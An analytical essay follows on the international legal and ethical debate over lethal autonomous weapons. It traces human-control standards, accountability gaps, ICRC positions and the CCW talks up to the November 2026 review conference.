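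All three approaches can accept C-RAM, but they differ on a hypothetical weapon that identifies targets very accurately across a whole region for days. Schuller's test could allow it, while Moyes would object that no commander had judged the individual attacks. The ICRC was closer to Moyes, though it did not say that each attack needs its own human decision. It held that IHL requires some human control over attacks, and it worried that nobody could predict when and where weapons that "hunt" over wide areas would strike.

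### Short reaction times and learning software

Several speakers relied on the operator's ability to stop a weapon. In the session on missile defence, participants asked whether these systems work too fast for an operator to realistically do so. The reply was that C-RAM operated for limited times. This supports trusting the commander's decision to switch it on, but it does not show that an operator could stop the gun before it fires. An operator who cannot react in time can only prevent later shots. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that the demand for human control conflicts with the weapon's performance when decisions have to be made within fractions of a second.

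The ICRC dealt with the problem more fully in 2019. To intervene, an operator needs to understand the situation, have enough time, and have a working link or physical control. Even then, people tend to trust a machine's output too readily. The ICRC considered supervision and a means of deactivation "absolute minimum requirements" but not a complete solution. This weakens any case for a weapon that depends mainly on its off switch. It weakens Ekelhof and Schuller's position less, because they never required a person to act just before the shot. Moyes wanted timely intervention to be possible chiefly for weapons that operate for longer, since these give a person a better chance to intervene.

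Software that learns while in use makes all three more difficult. One participant argued that each change in how such a weapon functions would in principle make it a new weapon and require a new legal review. Roff had described research on target-recognition software that would learn new targets in real time and add them to its library. A commander might then activate a weapon whose target list had changed since lawyers reviewed it.

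A speaker suggested restricting what the weapon can learn, for instance by letting it adapt its behaviour except in specified ways, or by building physical limits into it. Schuller likewise saw no objection to learning in functions that do not affect compliance with the law. This is reasonable for functions such as fuel management, but it effectively concedes the objection to learning in target selection. Engineers could also finish the training before deployment and freeze the software, which would remove the need for repeated reviews but would not make the software easy to understand. As the ICRC pointed out in 2019, users often cannot tell how a machine-learning system reaches its output, and image-recognition systems make mistakes that no person would.

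### The dispute over an accountability gap

If an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians, it may be hard to find anyone to punish. Colonel Zhang Xinli of China's defence ministry raised this problem at Versoix, saying it makes little sense to hold a computer responsible. Paola Gaeta, a law professor in Geneva, illustrated it with a program by Swiss artists that spent a fixed sum each day on the darknet and bought, among other things, ecstasy pills and a fake Hungarian passport. The possible culprits were the programmer, the user and the program. Criminal law presupposes human action, which rules out the program. A weapon's programmer is usually remote from the attack, so the remaining candidate is the commander.

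Gaeta argued that under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must show that the commander meant to attack civilians or knew for certain that the weapon would do so. A commander who merely accepted the risk would escape conviction. But Additional Protocol I makes the "wilful" targeting of civilians a grave breach, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read "wilful" to include accepting a risk. If an officer sent a weapon into a town after reading test reports that it sometimes mistakes farmers for fighters, the International Criminal Court might have to acquit, while a national court applying the protocol's standard could convict. For states outside the protocol, Gaeta's argument rests on customary law, which she said generally accepts the lower standard too.

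She saw no gap in state responsibility, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind. A state is responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces and owes the victims full reparation, even if an ordinary malfunction caused the attack.

The ICRC reached a similar view more cautiously. It noted that programmers and commanders may lack the knowledge or intent needed for a conviction, but that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon could be criminally responsible if the decision was reckless. It concluded that "there might not be an accountability gap" as long as a person decides to deploy the weapon. Its background paper for Versoix had said it was unclear how anyone could attribute responsibility for unpredictable operations, but the ICRC left that sentence out of the April paper.

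Gaeta's argument narrows the gap considerably, but some cases remain. If a commander relies in good faith on thorough tests and the weapon then kills civilians in a way nobody foresaw, no one has knowingly accepted the risk. The victims can seek reparation from the state, or perhaps damages from the manufacturer, but there is no one to prosecute. The same can happen when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but less predictable weapons would make it happen more often. The debate continued in March 2026, when ThePrint reported that In den Bosch, the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, said some want new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps.

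### The wording of the requirement

In 2016 the ICRC provisionally treated "meaningful", "appropriate" and "effective" control as synonyms. Moyes preferred "meaningful" but thought the adjective mattered much less than agreeing on what control consists of. One participant at Versoix wanted no adjective, arguing that control is either present or absent. The evidence about particular weapons suggests that control varies by degree, since their users had very different amounts of information and time to intervene.

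The Group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This allows for the ICRC's point that different weapons need different controls, but the phrase by itself does not specify when people must exercise control. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement CCW Group Governmental Experts Online Consultations* (2025), the chair's questions for a meeting in May 2025 included whether direct control is necessary. The ICRC had asked a similar question in 2016.

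Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair later moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing humanitarian law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. An earlier version had also required states to ensure that a weapon's effects are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of that requirement, which included two of the five elements in the ICRC's 2016 paper. Delegates were still adjusting the phrase at the Group's last session of 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's representative said the country preferred an earlier wording but could support "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

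## Whether existing law is enough or new limits are needed

Nobody at the Geneva talks disputed that humanitarian law already applied to autonomous weapons, but participants disagreed over whether it was enough. Britain thought it was and relied on its own legal reviews to apply it, while campaigners wanted a new treaty banning the weapons. The ICRC had no proposal of its own at first.

In 2011 the ICRC asked only that states consider the legal, ethical and social issues before developing and deploying autonomous weapons. In May 2014 it put six questions to the first meeting on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It asked which weapons the talks should cover, what "meaningful human control" meant and what states could learn from existing weapons. It also asked how a weapon could be lawful without a guarantee that it would perform in accordance with international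 humanitarian law, and whether armed forces needed autonomy if remotely operated weapons could do the same job. The last question, which the ICRC thought was perhaps the fundamental one, was whether autonomous weapons were compatible with the principles of humanity and the public conscience.

In April 2015 the ICRC told delegates that it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium" and that its thinking was still evolving. But it expressed serious doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. By April 2016 the ICRC said it had called on states to set limits on autonomy. The ICRC (2022) dated this call to 2015, so the change probably came within months of the April 2015 statement. The two positions are compatible, because states can limit where and against what a weapon is used without banning it.

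### Three routes to limits

In its paper for the April 2016 meeting, the ICRC described three approaches. States could strengthen their national legal reviews and their implementation of IHL. They could define "lethal autonomous weapon systems" as the weapons that raise legal or ethical problems, and set limits on those. Or they could work out what human control the law and ethics require, and base limits on that.

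A munition that circles over a region for hours looking for radars would raise a different question under each approach. Under national reviews, each defence ministry would decide for itself whether the munition was lawful. Under a definition, diplomats would have to negotiate whether it belonged to the problematic class. Under a human control standard, states would ask how wide an area it could search, and for how long, before its commander no longer knew what it would hit.

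The ICRC preferred to start from human control because states already broadly agreed that it was needed, on military as well as legal and ethical grounds. It also wanted states to improve their legal reviews in parallel. Starting with control was sensible given the dispute over definitions, though states had not agreed on what control consisted of. The ICRC accepted that a definition might eventually identify the same weapons for regulation or prohibition, so its preference was mainly about where to begin.

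In April 2016 the ICRC urged members to agree at the December review conference that future work would focus on where the limits should be. In its statement to that conference, the ICRC (2016) recommended that a Group of Governmental Experts continue the work of the previous three years. Members created the Group but did not commit to any limits.

### The case for existing law

British officials told the ICRC's meeting in March 2014 that existing international law was enough to regulate autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they said British lawyers review every weapon the country develops or acquires, checking it against the core rules of IHL and considering how the law is likely to develop. Other participants agreed that the law was adequate but thought extra guidance on testing and reviews would help.

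The United States also relied on national procedures. An American speaker said the Pentagon's 2012 directive was meant to make failures that cause unintended attacks less likely and less serious, but that no policy could eliminate them. Officials were to consider whether a weapon could resist malfunctions and hacking, whether people still made the decisions they ought to make, and whether a legal review had found the weapon lawful to use. In 2015 the American delegation told the CCW meeting that the talks concerned future weapons, which left those already in service to procedures like this one.

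The case for relying on existing law is that IHL applies whatever the technology. An attack on civilians is unlawful whether a rifleman or a computer picks the target. If the ICRC was right that most autonomous weapons could comply with IHL only under narrow conditions, the law already forbade commanders to use them under any others. A new treaty would risk either repeating that rule or forbidding weapons that forces could use lawfully. The ICRC accepted part of this argument, telling delegates in 2015 that nobody was developing these weapons in a "legal vacuum".

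General rules do not give governments a common answer about a particular weapon. Two governments can review the same munition under the same article, reach opposite conclusions and keep both reviews secret. Much of the argument that existing law is enough therefore depends on the quality of the reviews.

### What legal reviews can settle

A lawyer who reviews a rifle needs to know whether soldiers can aim it at a lawful target, since a soldier will decide later whom to shoot. With an autonomous weapon, the lawyer also has to judge in advance whether the weapon can do the targeting that the soldier would have done. The ICRC said in 2016 that this would demand "a very high level of confidence" in the weapon.

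Engineers had no agreed way to supply that confidence because there were no standard test methods. A speaker at the 2014 meeting said simulations could help but verifying complex software was very difficult, and in 2016 the ICRC was still asking how a reviewer should test reliability and predictability. More freedom of action makes a weapon harder to predict, so reviews are least dependable for highly autonomous weapons, where they are most needed.

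Few states carried out weapons reviews. The ICRC noted the "low level of implementation", without giving a number, and offered to advise governments that wanted to set up a review procedure. Some states that are not party to Additional Protocol I also conduct reviews. But a few ministries reviewing their own weapons cannot reassure countries that might face unreviewed weapons from elsewhere.

On testing, supporters of existing law can reasonably reply that poor test methods are a reason to improve the methods, and that a treaty would need better methods too. The draft elements before the Group of Governmental Experts in August 2026 included testing in realistic and variable conditions. They also required a weapon's targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, which someone would still have to measure.

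Other limits need much less measurement. A reviewer can establish whether a weapon is designed to attack people, or whether it switches itself off after 20 minutes, without predicting how it would behave in a crowded town. The better argument for common limits is that they would spare reviewers some of the judgements they are least able to make. The ICRC never asked states to choose between reviews and common limits. It called reviews a "critical measure" and described work on them as complementary to the CCW talks.

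### The case for a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted states to prohibit fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. Human Rights Watch (2016), a leading member of the coalition, told delegates preparing the December review conference that the CCW had never dealt with an issue that could have such far-reaching consequences. It argued that the conference could make a real difference in protecting soldiers as well as civilians.

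The practical case for a ban is that restrictions on use may not hold. At the ICRC's 2014 meeting, one participant argued that weapons performing simple tasks in predictable environments might be able to comply with IHL. Speakers and others replied that limiting weapons to such uses would be hard to enforce, particularly against non-state armed groups. Another participant warned of "mission creep", in which forces use a weapon designed for one narrow setting in wider ones. An army might buy a machine to guard an empty stretch of border, for example, and then move it to a road that refugees use. Some at the meeting also worried that attacking without risk to one's own soldiers would make it easier to go to war, and that opposing autonomous weapons would interact unpredictably.

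These are serious worries, but a ban would not remove all of them. An armed group that ignores restrictions would probably ignore a ban too. Inspectors would also struggle to verify that a state had complied when only a software upgrade separates a remotely controlled gun from an autonomous one. The main advantage of a ban is clarity, because commanders cannot gradually loosen the conditions for using a weapon that no state may own. But states would have to say exactly which weapons they were banning, and the campaign had not clearly defined how a ban would apply to those already in service.

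### The claimed benefits of autonomy

Two speakers at the 2014 meeting argued that autonomous weapons might one day protect civilians better than soldiers do, if the technology could comply with IHL. They said a machine would feel no fear or hatred, and could take more precautions before firing because it would not be trying to protect itself. It could also carry recording equipment and would have no motive to hide what happened.

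Several participants replied that weapons under remote control could provide many of the same advantages. This reply is strong on precautions and recordings, since a distant operator can also wait to see whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel, and the aircraft can film the whole attack. It is weaker on hatred, which a remote operator can still feel. It fails where an enemy jams the link or a rocket arrives too quickly for a person to respond. The ICRC allowed for such cases in May 2014, when it suggested that autonomy might not be necessary, "at least not in most circumstances".

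British policy offered some support for the reply, since at least one government with advanced forces did not then think it was giving up too much by keeping an operator. The officials who considered existing law sufficient also said that Britain was committed to using remotely piloted systems rather than highly automated ones, as "an absolute guarantee" of human authority over the release of weapons.

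One participant argued that states may have a moral duty to explore new technology if it might reduce the harm of war to their own forces and to civilians. A speaker replied that anyone reasoning from consequences must also weigh the risks, including proliferation and escalation, and how likely the benefits are. The speaker saw no evidence that robots would ever be able to make the complex judgements IHL requires.

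That answer was reasonable in 2014, but it depends on a technical forecast and becomes weaker as machines improve. A better lasting answer is that a duty to explore a technology is weaker than a duty to deploy it. States could fund research on better target recognition and use the results to warn a human operator that a target looks like an ambulance. The argument from harm would be much harder to reject if tests showed that adding a person reliably led to more civilian deaths in some setting.

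### Lawful weapons that may still be unacceptable

The ICRC's ethical argument applies even if machines make no mistakes. In its April 2016 statement, it said that, "regardless of whether or not such systems are lawful", humanity may insist that people keep making the decisions to kill and destroy. It appealed to the Martens Clause and reported a "sense of deep discomfort" with weapons beyond human control.

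Participants at the 2014 meeting had given reasons for that discomfort. Some said that the way people die matters even when they are lawful targets, and that respect for human dignity requires a human to make the decision to take a life. One participant thought that a community might feel more aggrieved if a machine had done the killing, especially if nobody could be held to account.

Some participants objected that the Martens Clause is not a separate test of a weapon's legality. They read it as a reminder to states that other international norms still apply when no treaty covers a new technology. Another participant objected that states have different ethical traditions and may not reach the same verdict.

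If the legal objection is correct, a lawyer reviewing a weapon cannot reject it merely because the public finds it repugnant. The objection does little to weaken the ICRC's request, however, because the ICRC was asking states to make new limits, which they may do for any reason they find persuasive. Public conscience had already helped to produce the ban on blinding lasers. If the clause cannot by itself outlaw a weapon that passes every other legal test, people who find the weapon intolerable have more need of a treaty.

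The objection about differing traditions is harder to answer. The ICRC inferred the public's discomfort from several years of debate, and almost everyone can reject weapons "beyond human control" while disagreeing about how much control is enough. The argument from dignity also has a gap. A distant artillery crew firing an unaimed barrage gives no individual consideration to the soldiers it kills either, and IHL does not forbid the barrage when the target area is a military objective. The argument does support distinguishing between machines that select people as targets and those that select objects such as incoming rockets, which have no dignity to respect.

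In April 2015 the ICRC asked delegates whether it would be morally acceptable for a machine to make life-and-death decisions. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a report the ICRC published in April 2018 after a round table with experts the previous August, argued that the process leading to a decision to use force matters morally, as well as the result. It found ethical concerns most acute for weapons that target people. In a news release for the CCW's annual meeting in November 2018, the ICRC said that a weapon should not be able to make its own "decision" about whom to kill.

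### From limits to a treaty

When the Group of Governmental Experts first met in November 2017, the ICRC said in its statement, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that members must now work to establish limits, but it still did not specify them. In May 2021, it recommended that states prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target human beings. It also recommended restrictions on all others, covering their targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, the situations in which forces use them, and human supervision. In *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, Maurer (2021) presented this position to the CCW's review conference that December as president of the ICRC and asked for legally binding rules.

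This policy was much firmer than that of 2016, but it grew out of the same paper. The restrictions closely match the factors the ICRC had listed then, and the prohibition of unpredictable weapons follows from its view that people cannot control what they cannot predict. The prohibition on targeting people rests on ethics as well as law. The policy also gave the ICRC an answer to the old complaint about its broad definition, since a rocket-defence gun could meet the definition and remain legal, subject to restrictions. In a June 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC said explicitly that the aim was not to ban all autonomous weapons. It argued that IHL "does not provide all the answers" and that new rules would also help developers by sparing them costly redesigns.

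On 5 October 2023, ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly asked states to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026, as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. They renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, shortly before the deadline. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes them as saying that the concerns were unchanged but "the risks have intensified".

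The same month, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked members to adopt the Group's draft elements and use them as a basis for treaty negotiations in 2027. The draft prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also contained the kind of predictability requirement that Human Rights Watch had opposed deleting, but it lacked two provisions that the ICRC considered essential.

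One proposed limit was a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents a person. This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. They might attack civilians, wounded soldiers or people trying to surrender. The ICRC also feared that armed groups and criminals would acquire them, and that police forces would adopt them although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

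The other missing provision would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Many objects become lawful targets only through their use. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to normal service before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status between launch and impact. The rule would allow a munition that searches for military radars but not one that searches for buses, even if its software recognised them reliably.

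The ICRC was nonetheless willing to start negotiations from the draft without these provisions, hoping to add them later. That was probably realistic in a forum that works by consensus, but a treaty without them might do little more than restate existing IHL, roughly as opponents of new law had always predicted.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members, now 128, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to the conference president, Julien Thoni, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Members chose the word "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate".

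About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The agreement to hold talks leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. One diplomat told reporters that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that it "remains a possibility".

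Thoni expected the work to determine which weapons states can forbid under IHL and which they can regulate. The ICRC's 2021 position has a similar division, but the ICRC wants some prohibitions that go beyond existing law. Prohibitions drawn from IHL alone might cover only weapons that the law already forbids. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing".

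The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a binding instrument and renewed its call for one.
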